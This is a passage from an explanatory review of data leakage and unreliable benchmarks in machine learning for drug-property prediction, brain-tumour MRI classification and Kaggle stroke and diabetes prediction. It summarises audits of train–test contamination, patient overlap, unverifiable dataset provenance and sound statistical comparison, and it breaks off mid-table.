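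The experiment shows that cheating would improve a model's rank, but not that the current leaders cheated. MapLight, another model, ranked in the top three on 17 leaderboards, more than the test-tuned model did. It used the same chemical descriptions for every property, so tuning to individual test sets can hardly explain its results. A high rank on many leaderboards is therefore much better evidence than first place on one. The test-tuned model also had an advantage because most of the other models were presumably not tuned this way. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that rankings on image and text benchmarks hardly change when everyone tunes on the test set.

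### Rerunning the leaders

Koleiev and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary user could rerun the leading models. Ten models held all the top-three places on the 22 leaderboards. Only three passed every check: MapLight, its variant MapLight + GNN, and CaliciBoost, which is entered for only one property. All three make their predictions with boosted decision trees.

Four models failed because of their software. The links to one model's code were broken, two would not install from their instructions, and one installed but crashed. Koleiev and colleagues did not ask the developers for help, because they wanted to know what a user could do with the public materials alone. They acknowledge that a few emails would probably have fixed many of these problems, so the failures are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

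The other three had problems with their data. In GradientBoost and XGBoost, two entries from the same developer, a mistaken line of code split the whole dataset again before tuning. The validation data therefore included some test molecules, so the models were in effect partly tuned on the test set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the error, GradientBoost fell from first to third on its leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth.

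MiniMol held first place on seven leaderboards. Its developers pre-trained the network on about six million molecules, after trying to remove the TDC test molecules by comparing SMILES strings, which represent chemical structures as lines of text. But one compound can have several SMILES strings, for example when one record includes the spatial arrangement of its atoms and another omits it. The hormone drug danazol stayed in the pre-training data for this reason. Koleiev and colleagues count this as leakage, but they do not report how MiniMol performs without the remaining test molecules. The benefit from the leakage may have been small, because the pre-training used other kinds of measurement, such as gene activity and quantum-chemical calculations.

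For the models that did run, the new scores were usually within 0.01 of the published ones. But MapLight and MapLight + GNN both scored much lower than published on bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream. Koleiev and colleagues suspect that TDC had changed the data, a problem known as benchmark drift, but they could not confirm this because TDC does not number its versions or keep a public list of changes. They recommend numbered versions, hidden test results and a rule that entrants submit working models instead of scores.

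Most of the group work at Receptor.AI, which develops models of this kind, and they present their own models as an example of good practice. That gives them an interest in finding fault with competing models. However, they published their code and a copy of the data, and the models they endorsed came from other groups.

### Errors in the data

Koleiev and colleagues left TDC's data unchanged so that their scores would remain comparable with the leaderboards. In *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) checked the data itself in 51 benchmark configurations, each a dataset with a particular split. TDC supplied 22 of them, MoleculeNet 9, a newer platform called Polaris 7, and datasets that pair drugs with proteins the other 13. The TDC selection includes 18 of the properties on the leaderboards but omits AMES, hERG,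 liver injury and one other measure of toxicity.

Schuh and colleagues first put every structure into a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same molecule would match. They then looked mainly for the following:

- duplicates, where the same molecule appears more than once in one part of the split
- contamination, where a test molecule also appears in the training or validation data
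- label conflicts, where the same molecule has contradictory results
- activity cliffs, where two very similar molecules have very different results

For yes-or-no properties, any disagreement about a molecule counts as a conflict. For numerical properties, two results conflict only if they differ by at least three standard deviations of the training data. If solubility values have a standard deviation of 1 unit, for example, records of −2 and −5 for the same molecule conflict, but records of −2 and −4 do not. Schuh and colleagues therefore found only the largest conflicts in the numerical data.

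Most of the datasets had some contamination, usually at a low rate. The highest rate was 4.95%, in TDC's data on how fast liver cells clear a drug. ClinTox, a MoleculeNet dataset on drugs that failed clinical trials because of toxicity, had the highest rate of severe label conflicts, at 0.74%. Polaris had contamination in only one dataset and no conflicts. The TDC rates may not apply exactly to the leaderboards, because Schuh and colleagues used random as well as scaffold splits.

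Two other studies checked the TDC benchmarks for overlap between development and test data, with different results. *ToxLens* reports six molecules in both parts of the hERG benchmark, so it does not present its score there as evidence of performance. *ADMET-EvO* reports no shared molecules between its development and test data. Differences in how each group standardised the structures could explain the discrepancy, as the danazol case suggests, and so could an unannounced change to the data. A paper that reports no overlap should therefore state how it matched the molecules.

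Activity cliffs can be real rather than errors. A small chemical change sometimes has a large effect, and chemists particularly want models that can predict when. Similarly, Schuh and colleagues stress that the same ligand can legitimately appear in both the training and test parts of a drug–protein dataset if it is paired with a different protein. The two entries can correctly have opposite labels, because a drug may bind to one protein and not to another. Exact pairs rarely appeared in both parts, and the worst case was 85 pairs, or 0.174%. Reusing a ligand is acceptable when testing whether a model can match known drugs to other proteins, but not when testing it on new drugs, since the ligand-only models in the PDBbind studies showed how much a model can predict from a familiar ligand alone.

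### Do the errors change the ranking?

Schuh and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding more of them to 41 datasets and retraining three kinds of model. In the most extreme tests, copying the whole test set into the training data raised the AUC by an average of 0.177, while repeating every training molecule with the wrong label lowered it by an average of 0.317. In a yes-or-no task, a model trained on each molecule once as active and once as inactive can't learn to tell the two classes apart, so its AUC has to fall towards 0.5.

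The real datasets have far fewer errors. If the AUC gain from copied molecules is proportional to their number, 5% contamination would add less than 0.01. This is a rough guess, because the relationship may not be linear. A gain that small would matter only between models whose scores are already very close, which is often true of the top entries on TDC.

In a second experiment, Schuh and colleagues trained six models on each of 28 datasets. They kept the models' predictions fixed and ranked the models again on many alternative test sets drawn from the original test molecules. Of those original molecules, 1.3% also appeared in the training data and 0.9% had duplicate or conflicting labels. Another 7.1% were close relatives of training molecules, and 31.5% shared a core structure with one. The remaining 59.2% were clean.

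On test sets containing only clean molecules, the original leader stayed in first place in 23 of the 28 datasets, so data errors do not usually explain why the best model came first. When Schuh and colleagues increased the share of test molecules that were identical or very similar to training molecules, the leader came first less than half the time in 15 of the 28 datasets. Extra conflicting labels were possible in only 14 datasets, and in 12 of these the leader also came first less than half the time.

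They also compared the order of all six models using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. With extra conflicts, the average *τ* was 0.33, which corresponds to about five of the 15 pairs being reversed.

However, rankings were also unstable on random test sets of the same size with no extra errors, so much of the change came from using few molecules. The six models were the group's own, and all were simple programs that use chemical fingerprints (lists of the small structures a molecule contains). The experiment shows that rankings of this kind are fragile, but it does not test any leader on TDC.

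### How often one split picks the right winner

Fredsgaard and colleagues measured this instability most thoroughly, comparing eleven methods on all 22 TDC datasets. The methods were LightGBM, five kinds of single neural network, and five ensembles that each average ten networks. They divided each dataset into five folds in ten different ways instead of using TDC's fixed test set, keeping similar molecules in the same fold, and repeated everything with five random starting points. Each method therefore had 250 scores per dataset, and the study required more than 1.8 million model fits.

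MC dropout, an ensemble that randomly switches off parts of each network, had the best average rank, at 2.7 out of 11, but its lead over the other four ensembles was not statistically significant. LightGBM won more individual datasets than any other method, but it did so badly on some that its average rank was only 6.4. LightGBM could be a reasonable choice for predicting a single property, but an ensemble would be better for someone who needs one method for all properties.

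Fredsgaard and colleagues then checked how often a smaller study would have found the same overall leader. A study with one test fold and one starting point did so in only 37.2% of cases. Testing once on each of the five folds gave a ranking closer to the full study's than testing five times on one fold with different starting points. TDC requires the less informative method, five runs on one test set.

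The type of split can also change which model scores best. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared four families of models on 52 combinations of property and metric, using three kinds of split. The table shows how often each family had the best score, however small its lead.

| Model family | Random split | Scaffold split | Split that separates similar structures |
|---|---|---|---|
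| Classical machine learning | 38 | 25 | 11 |
| Graph networks | 2 | 13 | 19 |
| Models that read SMILES text | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| Large language model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classical methods look clearly better on random splits, but they win only about a fifth of the comparisons on splits that avoid putting similar molecules in both the training and test sets. More repetitions cannot settle which result to rely on, because that depends on whether chemists will use the model on molecules like those it was trained on.

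### Comparing methods soundly

The most detailed advice for this field is in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025), written by eleven researchers, ten of them at companies. They compare a single split to a laboratory experiment that nobody repeated. For datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, they recommend five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data anew each round, which gives 25 scores per method. More folds would give more scores, but the training sets would overlap so much that the scores would not be independent enough for a statistical test.

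All methods must use the same splits, so that the comparison can be paired. An invented example with five splits shows why.

| Split | AUC of model A | AUC of model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

Model A averages 0.80 and model B 0.78. A beats B on every split, and the margin varies little, so a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.01. An unpaired t-test ignores that both models were scored on the same splits and gives a p-value of about 0.44, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 44% of the time if the models were equally good. Each model's scores vary by more than 0.08 across splits, mostly because some splits are harder for both models.

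Comparing eleven methods in pairs takes 55 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, nearly three of those tests would, on average, show a difference even if all the methods were equally good. Ash and colleagues therefore recommend a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which extends the paired test beyond two methods, followed by Tukey's test, which keeps the chance of any false positive among all the pairs at 5%.

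The 2024 preprint *Benchmarking ML in ADMET predictions* also combined cross-validation with statistical tests. According to Koleiev and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kamuntavičius and colleagues found that many of the small gaps between the top TDC entries are not statistically significant.

A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, so Ash and colleagues also want authors to report the size of the effect in terms that chemists can use. In their example, they predicted solubility for 2,173 compounds and counted a compound as soluble if it was above a common threshold. Soluble predictions from LightGBM and from ChemProp, a graph network, were about equally reliable. But out of every 100 soluble compounds, ChemProp found 17 more than LightGBM (confidence interval 15 to 19), and a chemist who used LightGBM as a filter would have discarded them.

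Ash and colleagues also suggest two limits for judging a score. The lower limit is the score of a program that always gives the average or most common answer. The upper limit depends on how much repeated laboratory measurements vary. If measurements of the same compound typically differ by a factor of two, a model with a smaller average error is suspicious. The range of the data also affects the score. On a well-known solubility dataset, a simple formula explained 68% of the variation, but only 33% within the narrower range typical of drug projects.

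Two methods can differ in performance even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Blopig's *Predicting ADME Properties with Machine Learning* describes an attempt to repeat a company's comparison of methods using only the public part of its data. For solubility, the public part had 2,173 compounds instead of 10,350, and only one pair of methods differed significantly. Ash and colleagues found clear differences with the same number of compounds, but the methods they compared had larger gaps in performance.

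Baselines need as much care as the new method. *Validating the validation* (2020) reanalysed a large comparison that had favoured deep learning, and found that support vector machines were competitive. Fredsgaard and colleagues recommend comparing every new method with a carefully tuned LightGBM and an ensemble of neural networks, because each does well in cases where the other may not.

Tuning results also depend on how the data are split. To save computing time, Ash and colleagues recommend choosing settings with a single validation set inside each training set. Fredsgaard and colleagues found that this approach typically led to the same settings as five-fold cross-validation less than 20% of the time, and that the resulting settings scored worse across the five folds. An author who tunes a new method thoroughly but tunes the baseline with a single validation set could give the new method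 an advantage that comes only from the tuning.

Even with these precautions, every split reuses the same compounds. Fredsgaard and colleagues point out that their p-values therefore show how much the result depends on how they divided the data, not how well it would hold for newly sampled molecules. Testing that requires new measurements, which the OpenADMET project now collects for contests in which entrants predict the measured values before seeing them.

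## Brain-tumour MRI: leaked images that leave the score unchanged

Many programs that classify brain tumours on MRI scans report accuracies above 98%, and most of them use the same few public image collections. In October 2026, an audit found that more than a quarter of the test images in the main collection had a near-copy in the training data. Removing those test images hardly changed the scores, but studies that retrained the models concluded that the copies were not harmless.

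### How one release became several datasets

The original dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, released by Jun Cheng and colleagues on figshare, a site for sharing research data. Each slice is a two-dimensional image of the head showing one of three kinds of tumour: glioma, meningioma or pituitary tumour. The release includes patient ID numbers and a division into five parts for testing. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) found that this division keeps all of each patient's slices in the same part.

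Later collections lost both the patient numbers and the division. SARTAJ, a set of 3,264 images posted on Kaggle in 2020, contains many figshare slices and some scans without tumours. Nickparvar, a Kaggle contributor, then combined figshare, SARTAJ and a third set, Br35H, into the Brain Tumor MRI Dataset, which became the main benchmark. Nickparvar noted that SARTAJ's gliomas were miscategorised and replaced them with figshare images. Chaki's *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset* reposted the collection on another site with the same note. Kaggle datasets often lose their provenance in this way, and the next section describes stroke and diabetes examples.

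The benchmark has also changed. *Advanced Brain Tumor Classification in MR Images Using Transfer Learning* describes the first release, with 5,712 training and 1,311 test images. A second release, from February 2026, has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, and is described as having no duplicates and no overlap between the two sets.

Researchers still use these data. *A web modular AI interface for brain tumor MRI classification*, from October 2026, calls the Kaggle collection widely used, and *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* lists several recent classifiers with accuracies of about 99% on brain-tumour scans. Some papers note that patient information is missing, including *Query-guided learning for efficient and interpretable multi-class brain tumor classification in MRI*. The original figshare slices do have patient numbers, but *Performance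 of convolutional neural networks for the classification of brain tumors* still divided the slices at random.

Because of their shared history, apparently separate datasets overlap. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found 83% of SARTAJ inside the Nickparvar collection, nearly all as identical files. Anyone who trains on the Nickparvar images and uses SARTAJ for "external validation" is therefore testing mostly on images from the same collection. Another popular set, with only 253 images, had a 49% overlap.

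Even hospital data can overlap with the Kaggle images. *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026) offers 5,941 "leakage-free" scans from a hospital in Bangladesh. The label refers to the dataset's own split. Only 1,675 scans remained after Asare (2026) removed copies of Kaggle images and repeated scans in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*.

### What the audit measured

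Vangala and colleagues looked for three kinds of overlap between training and test data: copies of the same image, different images of the same patient, and differences in source that give away the diagnosis.

To find copies, they shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculated the correlation between the brightness values of each test image, *x*, and each training image, *x′*:

$$\rho(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(x'_i-\bar{x}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-\bar{x}')^2}}$$

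Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the brightness of pixel *i*, and *x̄* is the image's average brightness. Two images counted as copies if their correlation was at least 0.98. Suppose an image had four pixels, with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A copy with more contrast, such as 30, 50, 70 and 90, has a correlation of 1 with the original, so the method detects it. The method misses a mirrored copy (40, 30, 20, 10), which has a correlation of −1. Real heads are roughly symmetrical, so a mirrored scan would have a correlation much higher than −1, but it could still fall below 0.98.

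By this measure, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a copy in the training data. A stricter threshold of 0.995 still found 432, so the count does not depend much on the cut-off. As a control, Vangala and colleagues ran the same check on children's chest X-rays and found no copies among the 624 test images. A common alternative, which compares short codes computed from each image, wrongly flagged 93% of the chest X-rays.

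The figshare originals have patient numbers, so the Kaggle images were matched to them to find patients shared between the training and test data. Only 201 test images could be traced, and 192 of those (95.5%) came from a patient who also had a slice in the training data.

The third check concerned the source of each image. The scans without tumours come from different sources than most of the tumour scans, so anything that reveals the source also hints at the diagnosis. Vangala and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. With no information about anatomy, the model separated tumour scans from tumour-free ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each class, so always answering "tumour" would score only 0.5. When choosing among all four classes,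 the model reached 0.652, where guessing gives 0.25.

### Removing the copies

Vangala and colleagues then trained nine networks, from a small hand-designed one to recent vision transformers, three times each. They scored the networks on the full test set, on the 1,140 test images left after removing the copies, and on 559 SARTAJ images that matched none in the Nickparvar collection. The table shows balanced accuracy on the four-class task.

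| Network | Full test set | Copies removed | Remaining SARTAJ images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed network | 0.589 | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.830 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| VGG-16 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Swin-T | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.903 |
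| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.891 |

Removing the copies raised the average score by 0.009, although one would expect it to fall. The increase came almost entirely from the three weakest networks.

Memorizing the copied images could have raised the best networks' scores only slightly. A network that gets 95% of the uncopied images right and has memorized every copied one would have an accuracy of 0.288 × 1 + 0.712 × 0.95, or about 0.964, on the full test set. That is a gain of only 1.4 percentage points, and even that did not appear.

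Vangala and colleagues suggest several reasons why the leaked images left the score unchanged. The copied images may be harder than the others. The training was short and altered the images at random, which discourages memorization. The networks may also do so well from other cues that memorizing single images adds nothing. To check whether the copied images were harder, they used a biomedical image model and a general image model, neither trained on these collections. The copied images were easier by 3.5 points for the biomedical model and harder by 10.1 points for the general one, so Vangala and colleagues reported that the check failed.

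Their main conclusion is that a stable score does not show that a benchmark is sound. A researcher who removed the copies and got the same score might declare the benchmark repaired, even though the shared patients and the differences in source would remain.

On the remaining SARTAJ images, the average score was only 0.030 lower. Vangala and colleagues write that three networks improved there, but their table shows an improvement only for ResNet-18. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average calibration error was 0.044 on the full test set and 0.048 on the SARTAJ images. The error rose for the three weakest networks and fell for the other six.

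These results are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. SARTAJ has doubtful labels. It also contains figshare slices, so the 559 images may include mirrored copies of training images or other slices from the same patients.

### Retraining gives a different answer

Removing test images does not change what the model learned, and the remaining test images may still have related images in the training data. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) showed how many do in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, where they audited the second Kaggle release and included mirrored and rotated copies in their search. The audit preceded their main experiment, which found that simulated quantum circuits did not improve tumour classifiers.

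| Finding in the 1,600 test images | Vangala and colleagues | Asare | Duong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in the training data | 460 (28.8%) | 569 (35.6%) | 1,269 (79.3%) |
| Traced to a figshare patient | 201 | 305 | 917 |
| Same patient in the training data | 192 | 296 | 915 |
| Neither a copy nor a shared patient found | not reported | 773 | 87 |

Many figshare slices were in the collection more than once, usually as a mirrored and an unmirrored version. Most of the 1,140 images that Vangala and colleagues kept were therefore probably not independent of the training data.

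Duong and colleagues measured the effect by training the same models on the same images with two different splits. The looser split kept together only the copies found in their older, less thorough search. The stricter split also kept together mirrored copies, rotated copies and all known slices from the same patient. With the stricter split, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 3.6 points for pre-trained networks that they trained further on the tumour images, and by 3.3 to 7.8 points when they trained only a new final part. For the networks trained further, the drop was concentrated in images with a copy or a shared patient, and accuracy on images without either showed no clear change.

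In an earlier version of their paper, Duong and colleagues estimated the effect of leakage at less than half a point. They now call that estimate wrong because the leaked and clean test images they compared also came from different sources, and because their search had missed the mirrored copies. The comparison by Vangala and colleagues has the same weaknesses, so their stable score doesn't show that leakage had no effect.

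Li and Oluwadare found that having the same patients in the training and test data raises scores even when no images are duplicated. They used the original figshare slices, in which they found no identical images, and trained four networks on two splits with the same numbers of images and tumour types. Letting patients appear in both sets raised balanced accuracy by 0.032 to 0.046. For ResNet-50 it rose from 0.939 to 0.982, which cut the error from about 6% to 2%. ResNet-50's calibration error also fell from 0.032 to 0.003, making its confidence scores look far more reliable than they would be for new patients. A follow-up experiment could not establish whether the networks benefited from the patient's anatomy, the scanner or something else the slices shared.

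Asare did not retrain the models on a cleaner split, but found that accuracy was 3.5 to 4.2 points lower on the 773 apparently clean test images. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because gliomas accounted for most of the models' errors and may make up a larger share of these images. Duong and colleagues found that 76 test gliomas came from the SARTAJ images that Nickparvar had meant to replace, while all the training gliomas came from figshare. Their fully trained networks recognised only 46% to 62% of these 76. These images test performance on a new source, and some may be mislabelled. They include 74 of the 87 images that Duong and colleagues considered clean.

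### Cervical cells from the same photograph

A study of cervical smears separated leakage from other effects of the split more cleanly. Laboratories photograph part of a smear under a microscope, and the makers of a dataset then cut out the individual cells. Cells from one photograph share its staining, lighting and focus. If a photograph supplies *k* cells, and each has a probability *q* of going into the test set, then the chance that a test cell has at least one "sibling" in the training data is

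$$1-q^{\,k-1}.$$

If a patient contributes four cells and a fifth of the data is randomly held out for testing, the chance that a test cell comes from a patient who is also in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The figshare brain scans have about 13 slices per patient, so a random split makes this overlap almost certain for any test slice.

In preregistered experiments, Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, compared splitting data by cell with keeping all cells from the same photograph on the same side of the split. On SIPaKMeD, one of the most popular datasets in the field, splitting by cell raised average accuracy from 96.18% to 97.14%, a gain of 0.97 points before rounding. On CRIC, which has more cells per image, it raised accuracy by 12.08 points, from 78.40% to 90.48%.

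Splitting by cell also draws the training cells from more photographs, which could itself raise accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues ran a second experiment on SIPaKMeD in which every comparison used the same test cells and equal numbers of training cells and photographs. Adding siblings of the test cells raised accuracy by 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.51). Adding 43% more photographs without siblings had no effect. The gain was about as large for test cells that shared no pixels with any training cell, so it did not depend on shared pixels. They did not repeat this experiment on CRIC, so they can't say how much of the 12-point gap comes from leakage.

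### What the networks actually use

The file-property model scored 0.959, close to the 0.965 of ResNet-18 and the 0.989 of the best two networks on the same task. But the networks receive only the pixels, after every image has been resized to the same dimensions, and never the file properties. The 0.959 therefore shows how strongly an image's source predicts its label, and Vangala and colleagues are clear that it does not show how a network reaches its answer. A network could detect the source from traces in the pixels, such as blurring, brightness or framing.

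For the chest X-rays, file properties predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly within the training data (0.992) but no better than chance on the official test set (0.496). A shortcut in the training data raises the test score only if it also works on the test data.

Vangala and colleagues also used heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Areas outside the brain contributed about 28% on clean images and 29% on copied ones. They take this as evidence that the networks use traces of the source rather than memorizing scans. But heat maps are a poor test for leakage. Ghosh and colleagues found nearly identical maps for models trained with and without siblings, although the siblings had clearly raised the scores.

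Duong and colleagues tested the networks more directly by changing the images. Removing the background and evening out the brightness barely affected accuracy, so those cues alone cannot explain the results. They then covered the tumours in the figshare images with a uniform grey. Among classifiers in which they had trained only the final part, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points, and on average about 2% or fewer of the covered images were labelled tumour-free. These classifiers therefore seem to detect tumours mainly from something other than the tumour's appearance. However, the grey patch still showed the tumour's position, size and shape, which were enough to predict its type 61% of the time.

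When Duong and colleagues trained such classifiers on figshare tumours and tested them on unrelated SARTAJ tumours, accuracy was 36% to 39%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three types. Fully trained networks may generalize better. Asare's six models scored within about a point of each other on the Kaggle test set, but ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on the 1,675 remaining Bangladeshi hospital scans. The best model did as well on the hospital scans as on the Kaggle test set, so high Kaggle scores do not always depend on cues from the Kaggle sources. But a developer could not have predicted from the Kaggle scores which model would do best on the hospital scans.

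### Which kinds of leakage raise scores most

Two studies compared several kinds of leakage under the same conditions, using tabular data instead of images. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran experiments on 2,047 datasets. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. The table shows the average increase in AUC.

| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
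|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs using all the data | 0.005 or less | about 0 |
| Filling in missing values using all the data | – | about 0 |
| Choosing input variables using all the labels | about 0, but 0.018 with many variables | 0.019 |
| Replacing categories with average outcomes from all the data | – | 0.024 |
| Putting copies of test cases in the training data | over 0.07 in extreme cases | 0.015 |
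| Choosing among models by their test scores | 0.040 | – |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 | – |

Both studies found that preparing the training and test data together, a mistake textbooks often warn against, did little harm if the preparation ignored the labels. Using the test labels or test scores did much more harm, especially in small datasets. In Roth's experiments, the gain from picking the best starting point had disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 cases.

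The effect of copies depended on the type of model. In Sharma's tests, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised the AUC by 0.026 for random forests but by only 0.007 for logistic regression. Scores already near 1 also had little room to rise. These differences help explain why close matches greatly improved one binding-affinity model on CASF, while copied scans made no visible difference to the brain-tumour networks.

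Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to images. Neither study provides much evidence about shared patients, because Sharma did not test related cases and Roth's only experiment with grouped records used advertisement-click data.

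## Kaggle stroke and diabetes data: popular datasets of unknown origin

Researchers have used two tables of patient records on Kaggle, one about stroke and the other about diabetes, to build more than a hundred clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease. Kaggle's brain-scan collections had lost much of their history, but auditors could trace many of the images to a documented release. Nobody has traced either table to such a release, and the records may not describe real patients.

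### What the tables lack

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, came across the stroke and diabetes datasets while looking for data behind prediction models. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) chose them for *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* because they were large, public and widely used in peer-reviewed papers, but had no clear provenance. Two datasets picked for their faults can't show how common the problem is among the more than 550,000 on Kaggle, so Gibson's supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, is planning an audit of 100. Barnett told Retraction Watch that the team might have been "just unlucky" (*Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*).

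Gibson and colleagues checked both tables against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. The items include who collected the data, where, when and under what conditions, how they sampled the patients, and whether they had ethical approval, according to ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026). The Kaggle tables scored 0 out of 9, as QUT (2026) reports. MIMIC-III's creators, by contrast, named the hospital the data came from and the years they covered.

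That score shows only that the documentation is missing. The evidence that the data may be invented comes from the values themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the tables contain thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, whereas real medical records usually have many gaps. Neither sign is conclusive. Careless merging of files can also produce duplicates, and the stroke table does have some gaps. *Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction* (2026), a preprint that uses the stroke table, reports that 201 of the 5,110 rows lack a body-mass index and 1,544 list smoking status as "unknown". Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that the data are authentic, which is a weaker claim than saying the data were made up. They advise against using either table to inform research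 or medical practice.

Even if the patients are real, the lack of dates is a serious problem. *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints* (2026) explains that the outcome in the stroke table is whether a person has had a stroke. A model for prevention needs measurements from before the stroke. Blood sugar often rises after a stroke, and many people then give up smoking, so later measurements would leak the outcome into the inputs. Nobody can check whether the measurements came before the stroke without dates.

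Kidney disease research shows how easily studies that use a popular dataset can end up doing a simpler task than prediction. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies, of which 60 used the same 400-case dataset or a direct copy of it, and another ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 detected existing disease rather than predicting future disease.

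### From Kaggle to the clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that built prediction models from the two tables, and 86 review articles that cited those models. The studies came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles.

Three models had evidence of clinical use, though judging by Retraction Watch's examples, it consists largely of the developers' own statements. One team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that it was introducing its model at a local heart clinic. These statements don't establish how many patients the models affected, if any. A medical device patent registered to two Californian universities also cites one of the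 models, but the citation doesn't show that the device depends on it.

The Medical Republic reports that developers built a further 11 models into computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly available online. Gibson and colleagues found no policy document that cited any of the studies.

Some researchers named a source for the stroke data, although its origin is unknown. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying", because they named different sources for the same data. The contradictions show that most of the stated origins are wrong, but an author could have copied a false description from a website or an earlier paper without checking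 it.

### Popularity as a justification

Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one paper on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published work. The paper's corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, replied that the dataset "remains a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation" and cited 25 other articles that had used it. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

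Wide use makes scores easier to compare, but it does not show whether the rows describe patients. The 25 teams did not check the data independently, and each could have relied on the others' acceptance of it. *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints* (June 2026) makes a milder version of the argument from wide use, introducing the stroke table as Kaggle data that other recent studies had also analysed.

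Retraction Watch describes a preprint from early July 2026 that used the criticism to justify its choice of the stroke table, calling the table "widely adopted" and citing Barnett's team for the number of articles that had used it. *Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction*, posted on 9 July, fits that description. It mentions about 290,000 downloads and presents the critics' count of 103 research articles as a reason to use the data. Its limitations section later cites the same source to disclose that the data's provenance is unverified and that the data may be synthetic.

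### How reviews hide the source

*The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a review article, lists ten of its included articles under "Kaggle data", next to three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. Kaggle is the site that hosts the datasets, so a reader can't tell from this label who collected the data or how many different datasets the ten articles used. The review nevertheless describes the range of dataset sizes and types as a sign of varied approaches.

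If several studies all used the stroke table, their evidence comes from the same 5,110 rows, and the repeated results are not replications. A doctor who reads that an algorithm did well in all of them may assume that it was tested on several groups of patients. The kidney-disease review avoids this mistake by sorting its studies by dataset, which shows how many depend on the same 400 cases. Barnett calls the effect of less careful reviews "laundering", because few readers go back to the original studies.

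Merging datasets can also hide their source. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle datasets, on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions, into one dataset of 143,960 "patient records" with a new permanent identifier. Later authors can cite that identifier without mentioning Kaggle. Although the merged file is much larger than the stroke table, merging adds no information about who the patients were.

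### Reproducible results without patients

*Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction* has public code and a fixed random seed, so another group should be able to reproduce its main AUC of 0.812. It also tested logistic regression (0.819) and the boosted-tree program XGBoost (0.822) on the same split, so the three scores are comparable. Its main finding is that exact values for age, blood sugar and body-mass index work better than broad categories, raising the AUC by an average of 0.052 over 30 new splits (p < 10⁻⁸).

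As in the drug-property comparisons, a tiny p-value over repeated splits shows only that the result is stable within this file, not that the file resembles any group of patients. Suppose, for example, that someone writes a program that generates 5,000 fictional people, half under 60 and half over 60. It gives a stroke to 2% of the younger people and 8% of the older people.

| Fictional group | Stroke | No stroke |
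|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 50 | 2,450 |
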